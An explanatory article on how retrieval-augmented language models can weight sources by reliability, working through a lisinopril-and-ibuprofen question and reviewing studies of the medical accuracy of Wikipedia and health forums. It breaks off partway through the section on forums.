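# How retrieval-augmented models should weight sources of differing reliability

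## How a retrieval system uses sources, and what makes a source reliable

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model retrieves documents and writes its answer from them. Without retrieval, a model answers from its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out things like a new drug, a hospital's own protocols or yesterday's news. Retrieval supplies the missing text when someone asks a question, and it gives readers something to check the answer against. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched a single source, a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. A system that searches the open web or a mixed medical library has many sources, some of which contradict each other, so it needs a way to decide how far to trust each one.

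Suppose a patient asks a retrieval system whether someone taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, can take ibuprofen. The search returns a Wikipedia article, a health forum thread, an entry from a drug compendium (a reference work on medicines, edited for clinicians) and the official drug label, which is the prescribing information on file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### From the question to the cited answer

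Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders cut each document into passages and store them in an index. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.

When the patient's question comes in, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well, often after the model has rewritten it into one or more search queries. The retriever, the component that does the searching, compares this list with the stored ones and returns the passages that lie closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

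sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The product q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the two lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1. Many systems also run a keyword search, which finds exact names well and paraphrases badly. This matters for the lisinopril question because the label's relevant passage refers to NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, the class that includes ibuprofen) and never mentions ibuprofen.

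After retrieval, the system reranks the passages, or reorders them before the model reads any, usually with a cross-encoder. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) explains that a cross-encoder scores the question and a passage as a pair, and so ranks more precisely than a comparison of two separate embeddings. It is also far slower, so systems apply it to a shortlist. The top few passages then go into the model's context, the text it reads before answering, and the model writes an answer with a citation for each claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the procedure into seven stages, but the order is the same.

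In newer systems, the model runs the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a pipeline, where the designer fixes the sequence in advance, from an agent, where the model decides as it works whether to search, what to look for and how many times. An agent might follow the lisinopril question with a second search on kidney disease. A rule about sources therefore has to hold for every search the agent makes, including ones the designer didn't foresee.

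Nothing in this chain requires the system to know where a passage came from. Weights of a kind were there from the start, though. In one version of the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the generator scored an answer separately against each retrieved passage, and the system added up the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor in each term is a weight proportional to the exponential of the inner product q · d, so a passage that scores one point higher counts about 2.7 times as much. Basing the weight only on similarity was reasonable when Wikipedia was the only source, but it is a much worse choice when the same index contains a forum thread and a drug label.

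### Similarity measures topic

*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), a paper on finding contradictions, gives the example of two sentences that put a town's population in 2010 at 1,200 and at 1,400. They contradict each other but lie close together in embedding space because they differ in a single number. Banerjee and Usbeck also built a test from real Wikipedia edits that had changed a fact. They reworded one version of a sentence, used it as the query, and checked which version ranked higher. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of queries. It gives higher ranks to sentences that match the query's wording and figures. If the same holds for questions, a patient who asks why ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril will tend to get passages that also assume the combination is safe.

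Negation causes similar problems. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negated version. One widely used embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity to the original of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. But when human annotators had rated the original and paraphrase as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. When annotators had rated the two as a rougher match, the models placed the negation closer in about half of the cases.

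*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) provides a more direct test. Each item in its benchmark has an opening statement and four possible continuations, one true and three with one small error each. The retrievers, which chose the continuation most similar to the opening, were typically right 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models used to build these retrievers scored 60–70% on the same items by choosing the continuation to which they assigned the highest probability. Training for search therefore seems to have removed much of the models' ability to pick out the true statement.

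Wu and colleagues then added 996 continuations from other questions to the original four candidates and tested the best retriever again. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they read as sensitivity to the number of distractors. Blind guessing among 1,000 candidates would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the result can also be read as showing that the retriever filtered out nearly all the off-topic candidates, then chose among the remaining four about as well as chance, which is 25%.

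Rerankers do somewhat better in some cases, but Wu and colleagues found that they too stayed well below their base models. A better search engine doesn't fix the problem either, and *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021) suggests that a more accurate retriever may even fetch more false passages if someone has written them to look relevant. Some designers therefore score relevance and accuracy separately. In *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, Upadhyay and Viviani (2025) use an ordinary search method to score how well each document matches the topic, and score its factual accuracy by comparing it with a text that a model has written from medical journal articles.

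### Medicine as the test case

The origin of a passage can also help indicate whether it is true, but only if someone has checked that source against the facts. In medicine, experts have counted the errors in encyclopedia articles, forum answers and drug references, and have graded individual web pages. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems, built collections in which assessors marked documents as helpful or harmful by comparing them with medical consensus. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) draws on 49 questions from these collections, each with at least one helpful and one harmful document. Errors in medicine have consequences, since a reader may soon act on a wrong answer about a drug. Medicine also has drug labels and guidelines that most experts accept as a standard, and counting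 errors would be much harder in fields without one.

The standard for the lisinopril question is the official label, RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), in force since 9 February 2026. According to its section on NSAIDs, taking one with lisinopril may worsen kidney function, and may even cause acute kidney failure, in patients who are elderly, are volume-depleted (short of body fluid, for instance from taking diuretics) or have weak kidneys. The effect is usually reversible. Doctors should check kidney function periodically in patients who take both. NSAIDs may also weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure.

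The label does not forbid the combination, and its advice on monitoring assumes that some patients will take both drugs. When the label does forbid a combination, its wording is different. It tells doctors not to give aliskiren, another blood-pressure drug, with lisinopril to patients with diabetes. Mayo Clinic's online lisinopril entry, which comes from the Micromedex compendium, makes the same general distinction between medicines that nobody should combine and medicines that a patient may combine with a changed dose or other precautions.

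### Accuracy, completeness, currency and harm

A source's accuracy is the share of its statements that are correct. Its completeness is the share of the needed facts that it states. The label passage gives five needed facts: the danger to the kidneys, who is most at risk, that the damage is usually reversible, the need for monitoring, and the weaker effect on blood pressure. Of the four retrieved passages below, the first three are imaginary and the fourth condenses the real label.

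| Document | Passage | Correct statements | Needed facts present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril's effect and can harm the kidneys. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Forum thread | Ibuprofen is fine with any blood-pressure pill. | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Compendium entry | NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril's effect and harm the kidneys, chiefly in patients who are elderly, volume-depleted or have weak kidneys. Check kidney function. | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
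| Official label | All five facts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Wikipedia passage here is completely accurate but leaves out most of what a patient needs. An older patient on diuretics could read it without learning that the warning applies to them in particular. The label's perfect score means little, because the sources are checked against the label itself.

An inaccurate source should count for less, but an incomplete one may deserve full trust for what it contains and need another source to supplement it. Incompleteness is common. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) derived 1,924 essential facts from expert answers to 200 medical questions. The top 16 passages that their system retrieved for each question together covered 40.7% of those facts.

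Currency is how up to date a source is. An accurate page can become wrong without being edited, for example when a regulator adds a warning that the page doesn't include. For a RAG system, what matters is the age of the copy in its index. Wikipedia's editors may correct an article within the hour, but a system that still searches a copy from December 2018 won't retrieve the correction.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, even though some matter much more to patients. The FDA file that contains the kidney warning also records that the tablet is red and round. Misstating the color and denying the kidney risk would each count as one error. If p is the probability that a statement is correct and h is the harm from acting on it when it is wrong, the expected harm of relying on it is (1 − p) × h. A 5% chance of error may be tolerable for a tablet's color but far too high for a dose.

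True statements can also cause harm. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that answers can reproduce their sources accurately and still mislead patients, who may come away with a quite different understanding than they would have gotten from the original page. An answer that quoted only the blood-pressure effect would be an example.

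### Credibility and citation support

Credibility is how trustworthy a source looks. A confident tone, a list of references and a famous name all add to it, and a forum post can have the first two. Credibility is useful to the extent that it correlates with accuracy, which has to be measured. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) criticize an earlier method that sorted documents into high and low credibility by the reputation of their source. They argue that many sources have little or no reputation, and that reputation may not match reliability.

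An answer has citation support if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer can have full citation support even when the source is wrong. For example, a model that tells a patient "ibuprofen is fine with any blood-pressure pill" and cites a forum thread that says so has misinformed the patient, even though the citation is accurate.

A statement can also be true when its citation is poor. Kim and colleagues had medical experts examine the references in answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both since overtaken by newer models. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited contained any fact essential to the question. Yet among statements that cited a passage with no essential fact, 95.2% of GPT-4o's and 85.3% of Llama's were factual. The measure is a bit rough, since a passage can support a minor statement without containing anything essential. Still,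 the gap between the passages' relevance and the statements' accuracy is wide enough to show that a poor citation is weak evidence of a false statement. A system that scored its sources by how well its answers cite them would not be measuring the sources' reliability.

### Reliability priors and weights

The reliability prior of a source is the probability, set before reading a passage, that a statement from that source is correct:

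r(s) = P(statement is correct | it comes from source s)

A source's prior is an estimate of how often its statements are correct, and counting the source's errors can show that it is wrong. If a system assigns a drug compendium a prior of 0.95 and pharmacists find errors in a fifth of its statements, the prior was too high. The system may then adjust the estimate for a particular passage after reading it. For example, a forum post that repeats a drug label's warning word for word deserves more trust than the average post on that forum.

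A weight is a number that sets how much a source counts in ranking or answering. It is a design decision that can be judged only by its results. The simplest scheme multiplies each passage's similarity score by a number set by hand for its source type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this scheme on a small health collection.

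A source's weight can differ from its estimated reliability. Hwang and colleagues convert an estimated reliability w into a weight v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources and also the largest number of different answers they could give. With four sources, a reliability of 0.9 becomes a weight of 2.6 and a reliability of 0.5 becomes a weight of 1, so the first source counts 2.6 times as much as the second although it is only 1.8 times as likely to be right. A source that is right a quarter of the time, the same as guessing among four answers, gets a weight of zero.

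Hwang and colleagues also distinguish reliability from coverage, the probability that a source has anything relevant to a given question. In some of their simulations, a source gives factual information 90% of the time and has a relevant document for only 60% of questions. Combining the two into one number would penalize a specialist reference for lacking information on subjects it was never meant to cover.

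A prior also depends on what counts as a single source. Hwang and colleagues allow a source to be as large as a news website or as small as one social media account. For the lisinopril question, a system that treats the whole forum as one source gives the same prior to a pharmacist who posts there and to a stranger who has taken both drugs for years and feels fine.

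## How accurate Wikipedia is on medicine

Researchers have compared Wikipedia's medical articles with textbooks, drug references and journals for almost two decades. Smith (2020), in *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, reviewed work published up to June 2019 and found 89 papers on Wikipedia and health, 47 of which assessed its quality. Smith describes their results on reliability as "varied at best", and many of the studies counted different things. One group found that 99.7% of the statements it checked were correct, while reviewers in another study judged that about a quarter of the statements in their sample did not match the medical literature.

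### Drug articles

The 99.7% figure comes from Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*. They drew 100 drugs at random from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich learn. For each drug, they collected the information in two German textbooks on its uses, mechanism, side effects, contraindications (when a patient should not take it) and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, processes and gets rid of it). They kept only the facts that appeared in both books, about 55% of the material, and looked for them in the March 2013 version of German Wikipedia.

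Wikipedia contained 83.8% of the facts in the textbook list, and 99.7% of what it stated about them was correct. The paper's formula for accuracy divides the number of correct statements in Wikipedia by the number of facts in the whole list, which would cap Wikipedia's score at 83.8%. Kräenbring and colleagues must instead have divided by the number of facts that Wikipedia mentioned.

German Wikipedia left out about 60 facts for each one it got wrong. It lacked 224 facts, or 16.2% of the full list, so the list had about 1,380 facts and Wikipedia covered about 1,160. At an error rate of 0.3%, three or four of its statements were wrong.

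Six pharmacology lecturers reviewed the 224 missing facts. Counting as gaps only the 84 that at least five of them judged relevant to a basic course raises completeness to 93.9%. This adjustment is generous, because the threshold for relevance was high and a patient may need facts that a basic course can skip.

German Wikipedia's completeness ranged from 91.3% for a drug's uses to 68.0% for pharmacokinetics. Kräenbring and colleagues classed drug interactions as pharmacokinetics, so the question about lisinopril and ibuprofen falls in its least complete category. In June 2014, they checked English Wikipedia's coverage of 50 drugs against two English-language textbooks and found similar accuracy but higher completeness, at 93.1% overall and 87.2% for pharmacokinetics.

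Wikipedia looks much worse when compared with a drug compendium. Clauson and colleagues (2008), in a conference abstract also titled *Accuracy and completeness of drug information in Wikipedia*, looked up a fixed set of questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, an edited compendium. They found answers to 40.0% of the questions in Wikipedia and 82.5% in Medscape, and no gross errors in Wikipedia. According to Kräenbring and colleagues, Wikipedia mainly lacked information on doses, interactions and contraindications.

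Wikipedia omits drug doses on purpose. In *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion*, Heilman, Kemmann and colleagues (2011) note that its style manual discourages editors from giving doses, because such detail rarely belongs in a general encyclopedia and because a corrupted dose could seriously harm someone. They all belong to WikiProject Medicine, the volunteer group that coordinates Wikipedia's medical articles, and they criticize Clauson and colleagues for not mentioning the guideline.

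A later study lets us estimate how much of the gap the rule explains. In *A comparison of the content and primary literature support for online medication information*, Hunter, Lee and Persaud (2018) compared Wikipedia with Lexicomp, a subscription compendium, using entries saved in August 2016 for five of the six drugs that Canadian doctors prescribed most often. A medical student checked each entry for 16 kinds of information, or 80 items per source. Lexicomp had 76 of them (95.0%) and Wikipedia had 34 (42.5%).

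Seven of the 16 kinds of item concerned dosing and instructions, and Wikipedia had 7 of those 35 items. Of the other 45, Wikipedia had 27 (60%) and Lexicomp had 44 (98%). Leaving out dosing and instructions shrinks the gap from 53 percentage points to 38, so the rule against doses explains less than a third of the original gap. All five Wikipedia articles covered pregnancy, but none had anything under "safety considerations", which Lexicomp covered for every drug. The 60% figure may overstate Wikipedia's coverage, since an item counted as present however little the article said about it. Where both works covered an item but differed, Wikipedia never gave more information.

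Hunter and colleagues also searched the medical literature for side effects that only one of the two works listed. They found support for all seven that appeared only in Wikipedia and for 191 of the 302 that appeared only in Lexicomp. Some of the side effects Wikipedia omits may therefore have little evidence behind them. Alcock (2019), in *Lexicomp Provides More Comprehensive Drug Information than Wikipedia in Small Sample Comparison*, cautions that five drugs are too few to support a general conclusion about either work, and that one person did the screening and fact-checking.

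*Accuracy and completeness of drug information in Wikipedia medication monographs* (Reilly, 2017) is the least favorable of the drug studies. It checks information on 20 leading brand-name and generic drugs against the official US product inserts. Wikipedia's average score was 18.55, compared with 38.4 for the Micromedex compendium. Reilly concludes that Wikipedia lacks the accuracy and completeness of standard clinical references. But the score combines accuracy with completeness, so a page with many gaps and no errors could have scored as badly as one with many errors. The result is consistent with the other drug studies, but it can't show whether Wikipedia's statements were false.

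### The dispute over ten common conditions

The figure of one statement in four comes from Hasty and colleagues (2014), who studied Wikipedia's articles on ten of the costliest medical conditions in the United States. The conditions included hypertension, diabetes, back pain and lung cancer, according to the trade news site Health Imaging. According to Heilman and Furst's *Is Wikipedia's Medical Content Really 90% Wrong?*, ten students and residents in osteopathic medicine each read the April 2012 versions of two articles, so every article had two reviewers. The reviewers identified each statement of fact and looked for it in a peer-reviewed source. They started with UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, and then used any search engine they chose.

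Hasty and colleagues reported a statistically significant mismatch with the literature in nine of the ten articles, all except the one on concussion. *Medical Information on Wikipedia* (2014), a blog post that went through the paper's data, puts the share of mismatched statements at 24%. Scientific American wrote that Wikipedia "can be shockingly wrong", and Heilman and Furst complain that the popular press misread the study as showing that as much as 90% of Wikipedia's medical content was wrong.

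Even the nine in ten depends on a statistical mistake. Hasty and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired yes-or-no results, such as whether each of 100 facts is right in Wikipedia and right in a textbook. The test ignores the pairs that agree and compares the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement. Chen (2014), in a letter to the journal headed *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, points out that the study had no such pairs. Chen takes one group of statements about osteoarthritis as an example:

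| | Matched the literature | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 19 | 13 |

With the rows in this order, the test compares 4 with 19 and gives a highly significant p-value of 0.003. Swapping the rows makes it compare 13 with 9 and gives a p-value of 0.522, which is far from significant. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so neither p-value is meaningful. Chen suggests using the average rate of agreement with the literature instead, which was 78.3% across the ten articles, with a range of 65.9% to 91.0%.

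It is still worth asking whether the other fifth or so of the statements were false. Heilman and Furst suspect that reviewers marked a statement as a mismatch when they simply couldn't find it. They also report that the two reviewers of an article disagreed in 37% of cases about whether the literature confirmed a statement. Suppose that each reviewer had marked 24% of the statements as mismatches completely at random. The two would then have disagreed this often:

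2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 36%

The comparison is rough because the share of mismatches varied between articles. But if the 37% figure is right, the reviewers agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Two people detecting real errors should have agreed much more often.

Heilman edits Wikipedia and so has a stake, and the 37% comes from Heilman and Furst's reading of the study. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The paper did not list any of the errors, and Heilman and Furst say that Hasty declined to release the data. As an example of an error, Hasty told interviewers that Wikipedia called for three blood pressure checks before diagnosing hypertension, when doctors should make two. Heilman and Furst reply that Wikipedia's version reflected the guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. In another letter, Fraser (2014) objects that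 the reviewers chose their own sources for comparison, that nobody had checked the quality of those sources, and that single articles were used to represent whole fields, such as lung cancer for all cancers.

Chen is less dismissive and accepts that reviewers may have missed some confirming sources, but expects the effect to be small. The poor agreement between reviewers makes that hard to believe. The 24% is better read as the share of statements that a trainee failed to confirm than as an error rate.

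### Cancer and mental disorders

Two studies compared Wikipedia with professional sources written partly or wholly for the public. Wikipedia did much better in these studies than in the comparisons with drug compendia.

*Accuracy of Cancer Information on the Internet* (Rajagopalan, Khanna et al., 2010) compared Wikipedia's articles on ten cancers with the patient pages of the Physician Data Query (PDQ), the US National Cancer Institute's peer-reviewed database. Medically trained raters scored both sources against a checklist of statements from standard oncology textbooks. Errors that at least two raters agreed on made up less than 2% of the information in each source. Requiring two raters to agree excludes false alarms but also some real errors, and these raters agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.53).

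The researchers had expected Wikipedia to be less complete than PDQ, but it wasn't. Wikipedia's average score for depth of coverage was 34.2 out of 72 and PDQ's was 29.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both sources left out more than half of what the checklist covered. The clearest difference was in readability: PDQ required about a ninth-grade reading level, and Wikipedia about two years of college. The full paper followed in 2011. *Cancer Information on Wikipedia as Accurate as on PDQ but Harder to Understand*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the paper reached the same conclusions on accuracy and depth, and that Wikipedia added new findings sooner.

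In *Quality of information sources about mental disorders*, Reavley, Mackinnon and colleagues (2012) had experts rate Wikipedia, 13 other websites, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a leading psychiatry textbook. In mid-2010, they collected the text these sources had on ten topics related to depression and schizophrenia. They chose topics that were controversial or changing quickly, such as whether antidepressants raise the risk of suicide in young people. After they removed anything that identified the source, three psychologists rated the texts on depression and three others rated those on schizophrenia, all on five-point scales.

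Wikipedia had the highest average rating for accuracy on both disorders. Across all ten topics, it also came first for breadth, currency and referencing, although the textbook had broader coverage of schizophrenia. It rated poorly only for readability. The accuracy ratings for depression deserve less confidence than those for schizophrenia, since the sources differed little and Wikipedia's ratings varied a good deal between topics. All six raters also worked at the same institution. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which experts judged Wikipedia without knowing the source, so prejudice for or against it is unlikely to explain the result.

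### Omissions and false statements

| Study | Wikipedia text checked | Comparator | Wrong or unconfirmed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauson and colleagues | Drug articles, 2008 or earlier | Medscape Drug Reference | No gross errors | 60.0% of questions unanswered (Medscape: 17.5%) |
| Rajagopalan and colleagues | 10 cancers, 2010 or earlier | Oncology textbooks | Under 2% (PDQ: under 2%) | Scored 34.2 of 72 for depth (PDQ: 29.9) |
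| Reavley and colleagues | 10 mental health topics, 2010 | Judgment of six psychologists | Best accuracy rating of 16 sources | Best overall rating for breadth |
| Hasty and colleagues | 10 conditions, April 2012 | Peer-reviewed sources that reviewers chose | 24% | Not counted |
| Kräenbring and colleagues, German | 100 drugs, March 2013 | Two textbooks | 0.3% | 16.2% |
| Kräenbring and colleagues, English | 50 drugs, June 2014 | Two textbooks | Similar to German | 6.9% |
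| Hunter and colleagues | 5 drugs, August 2016 | Lexicomp; medical literature for side effects | None of the 7 side effects that only Wikipedia listed | 57.5% of items (Lexicomp: 5.0%) |
| Reilly | 20 drugs, 2016 or earlier | US product inserts | Combined score of 18.55 (Micromedex: 38.4) | Same combined score |

Most studies that looked for both errors and omissions found far more omissions. Shafee, Masukume and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Wikipedia's medical content*, draw the same conclusion from the literature and attribute the gaps to a shortage of volunteers, who cover some topics much better than others. Several of these researchers, including Heilman, have an interest in Wikipedia's reputation, but independent studies of drug articles support them on this point. Heilman and colleagues relay a more troubling explanation for some gaps, a finding by Clauson and colleagues that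 drug company representatives had deleted material that made their products look unsafe.

However, most of these studies use a method that finds omissions more easily than errors. Kräenbring and colleagues looked in Wikipedia for facts taken from textbooks, so they could find a false statement only if it concerned one of those facts. If an article had recommended a worthless herbal remedy that neither textbook mentioned, they would not have counted an error. Facts that appear in two student textbooks are also among the best established in pharmacology, and Wikipedia editors can easily look them up. The 99.7% accuracy rate therefore applies to settled facts, and the rest of an article may be less accurate.

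Hasty and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, checking Wikipedia's statements against the literature. This method can catch false statements anywhere in an article, but not omissions. It also suits a retrieval system better, because a retriever may return any passage, including one on a subject that no textbook covers. If the 24% were a true error rate, it would exceed the share of facts missing in either of Kräenbring's comparisons, and false statements would be a bigger problem than omissions. The main reason to reject 24% as the true error rate is that the reviewers agreed poorly with each other.

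The study by Reavley and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about the material that checklists miss. Its raters judged whole extracts on subjects where experts disagree and errors should be more common, and they still rated Wikipedia highest for accuracy. But ratings on a five-point scale don't give an error rate. None of these studies measured what share of sentences in Wikipedia's medical articles are false using a method that two graders could apply with the same result.

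The claim that omission is Wikipedia's larger fault also needs to be checked against other sources. Wikipedia's cancer articles and the National Cancer Institute's patient pages both left out a great deal. On mental disorders, Wikipedia's coverage was broader than that of most of the professional websites. Its gaps look unusual only in comparison with drug compendia, which are meant to list every dose, interaction and side effect. Smith therefore considers comparisons with tools for clinicians methodologically dubious and prefers comparisons with other free general references.

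Smith's objection is fair as a defense of Wikipedia's editors, who never set out to write a compendium. It has less force for someone building a retrieval system, who may have both works in the index and has to choose between them. Wikipedia can't answer a patient's question about a dose if the figure is missing, whether by policy or by neglect. The policy does make the gap predictable, so the system's designer can send questions about doses to another source. The rule isn't absolute, since Hunter and colleagues found doses for particular uses in two of the five articles, those on levothyroxine and aspirin.

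### How far the results still apply

None of the comparisons in the table used Wikipedia text from later than 2016, so they miss ten years of edits. Kräenbring and colleagues counted an average of 263 edits per drug article in German Wikipedia. They also rechecked the articles on five statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) that a 2011 study had criticized, and found them much improved, but published no figures. Shafee and colleagues also describe accuracy as rising over time, though completeness and readability were still the main weaknesses in 2017.

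Wikipedia also has many more medical articles now. Shafee and colleagues counted 30,000 in English in March 2017, and *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* gives a figure of more than 45,000 for May 2024. The two counts may define a medical topic differently, but if they are comparable, a third of today's medical articles did not exist when researchers made the comparisons above.

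The older studies mostly sampled articles on common drugs and diseases, which attract the most attention from editors. Wikipedia's volunteers grade their own articles, and their 2017 grades put 83% of the most important medical articles in one of the top three classes. Fewer than 1% of all medical articles had passed an internal peer review. An evaluation of a broader sample was less favorable than the studies of common drugs. Rechenberg and colleagues judged 42.5% of 211 medical articles good enough for use in medical examinations and clinical work (cited in Wang and Zhang, 2023, *A Study on User-Oriented Subjects of Child Abuse on Wikipedia*). In their own data, which end in 2017, Wang and Zhang found that Wikipedia lacked content on typical forms of child abuse.

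An average for the whole encyclopedia can therefore be a poor guide to a particular article. Smith goes further, calling it futile to generalize from any one study to all of Wikipedia's medical content. A system that answers questions about rare diseases would do better to weight articles separately, and it could use the volunteers' grades as one input.

The accuracy of a page also depends on when the system copied it. Heilman and colleagues cite a study of damaged Wikipedia articles in which editors repaired 42% within a single viewing, but 11% were still damaged after 100 viewings. A system that copies a page while it is damaged keeps the damage until it next updates its copy.

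Finally, the language editions differ in quality. In the two comparisons by Kräenbring and colleagues, the German edition lacked 16.2% of the textbook facts and the English edition 6.9%, though the drugs and textbooks differed. McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia* describes a study of how Wikipedia covered diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 19 languages. The English and German articles were rated "fair" and most of the others "poor". Editors of other editions also still cite sources that English-language editors have rejected as untrustworthy. A system that searches in several languages should treat each edition as a separate source.

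## How accurate health forums are

Published error rates for health forums differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Accuracy and self correction of information* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) found false or misleading statements in 0.2% of the messages on a breast cancer mailing list. *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn, 2023) found misinformation in 26.1% of the statements in two Italian Facebook groups on mental health. Some communities are surely more accurate than others, but much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as an error and whether they divided the errors by messages or by statements. Anyone setting a reliability prior for forums has to account for these differences first.

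### Checking advice against medical references

*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) is the study most like the Wikipedia comparisons. Farrell, a health sciences librarian, collected six months of questions from two parenting forums, BabyCenter and What to Expect, and checked the advice against UpToDate and three other clinical references. The references fully or partly supported 54.1% of the advice on BabyCenter and 47.2% on What to Expect.

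These figures make it sound as if half of the advice was wrong, but the references contradicted only 16.2% and 6.3% of it. For another 23% and 25%, Farrell found no evidence either way, often because the advice concerned natural remedies with little research behind them. The remainder was presumably advice on prevention, which Farrell did not assess. One way to calculate accuracy is to leave out the advice that the references couldn't settle:

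BabyCenter: 54.1 / (54.1 + 16.2) ≈ 77%

What to Expect: 47.2 / (47.2 + 6.3) ≈ 88%

The forum with the smaller share of supported advice now ranks as more accurate. Both figures are imprecise because BabyCenter supplied only 74 pieces of advice and Farrell judged everything alone. They may also overstate how accurate the forums would be as sources for a retrieval system, which can return an untested remedy as easily as a sound one.

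In *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*, Knoepke, Slack and colleagues (2018) assessed whether advice suited the patients who would read it. The board was for people with implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. Of 82 pieces of medical advice, 50% were appropriate, 24% were inappropriate for most patients, 6% were controversial, and 20% lacked the context needed to judge them. Members tended to understate the risks of surgery and overstate the danger of everyday electrical devices. Their general explanations of how defibrillators work were better than their specific instructions, such as which vitamins to take. This is a problem for retrieval because patients often ask specific questions, and the replies that best match those questions may be the least reliable.

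Quality also varies by topic. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) had 17 people, eight of them doctors, rate 25 threads from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The assessors scored each thread from 1 (best) to 5 on accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and usefulness, for a total between 5 and 25. Of 78 complete assessments, 25 fell in the best band (5–10), 38 in the next, 12 in the third and 3 in the worst (21–25). But threads about chickenpox received 17 of the 20 worst assessments, while those about HIV received two and those about diabetes one.

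Only two of the five criteria concern whether the facts are right and complete, so these scores are not accuracy rates. The researchers also picked the threads by hand, and the assessors often disagreed about the poor ones. One thread was about whether a five-month-old baby was too young to expose to chickenpox. One doctor gave it a total of 10, in the best band, and another gave it 23, in the worst.

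*Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use* (Van Berkel, Lambooij and Hegger, 2015) found an even larger difference between topics. A pharmacist on the team assessed 2,538 Dutch message-board posts that gave information about medicines. Only 2.5% were clearly incorrect, but another 15% were disputable, for example because they told readers to change a dose. The disputable share was 7% for diabetes, 14% for ADHD and 49% for ALS, a fatal nerve disease with few treatments. The ALS figure was high mainly because of one thread about an untested food supplement regimen. A model that uses a single prior for all health forums would miss such differences.

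### Replies, threads and top comments

In *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems*, Kamiński, Borger and colleagues (2020) graded 3,550 replies on a Polish forum about digestive complaints. They classed 35.4% as rational, 19.5% as neutral (unlikely to help or harm) and 4.4% as harmful. Most of the rest did not address the problem or suggest anything to do about it. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave risky advice or ignored a symptom that can point to serious disease, such as blood in the stool or weight loss. They always counted advice to see a doctor as rational, and almost half of the rational replies gave it. Such advice is good but gives a retrieval system little information for answering a question.

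A patient who reads a whole thread is more likely to meet harmful advice than the 4.4% suggests. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, and harmful replies fall at random, the probability that a thread of n replies contains at least one is:

P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Polish forum had about three replies per answered thread, which gives 1 − 0.956³ ≈ 13%. For a thread with ten replies, the figure would be 36%.

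Fewer than one reply in twenty was harmful, and the 157 harmful replies were concentrated in 87 of the 1,172 answered threads (7.4%). If they had been spread at random, about 13% of the threads would have contained one. Harmful replies were especially common where they could do the most damage. Of the 159 answered threads in which the poster described an alarm symptom, 42 (26.4%) contained at least one harmful reply, compared with 45 of the other 1,013 (4.4%).

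Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a reply can ignore an alarm symptom only if the poster has mentioned one. The danger is still real, and retrieval can increase it. If a system stores each reply as a passage separate from the question, a reply such as "mine cleared up when I stopped eating dairy" looks harmless even when the poster had mentioned bleeding.

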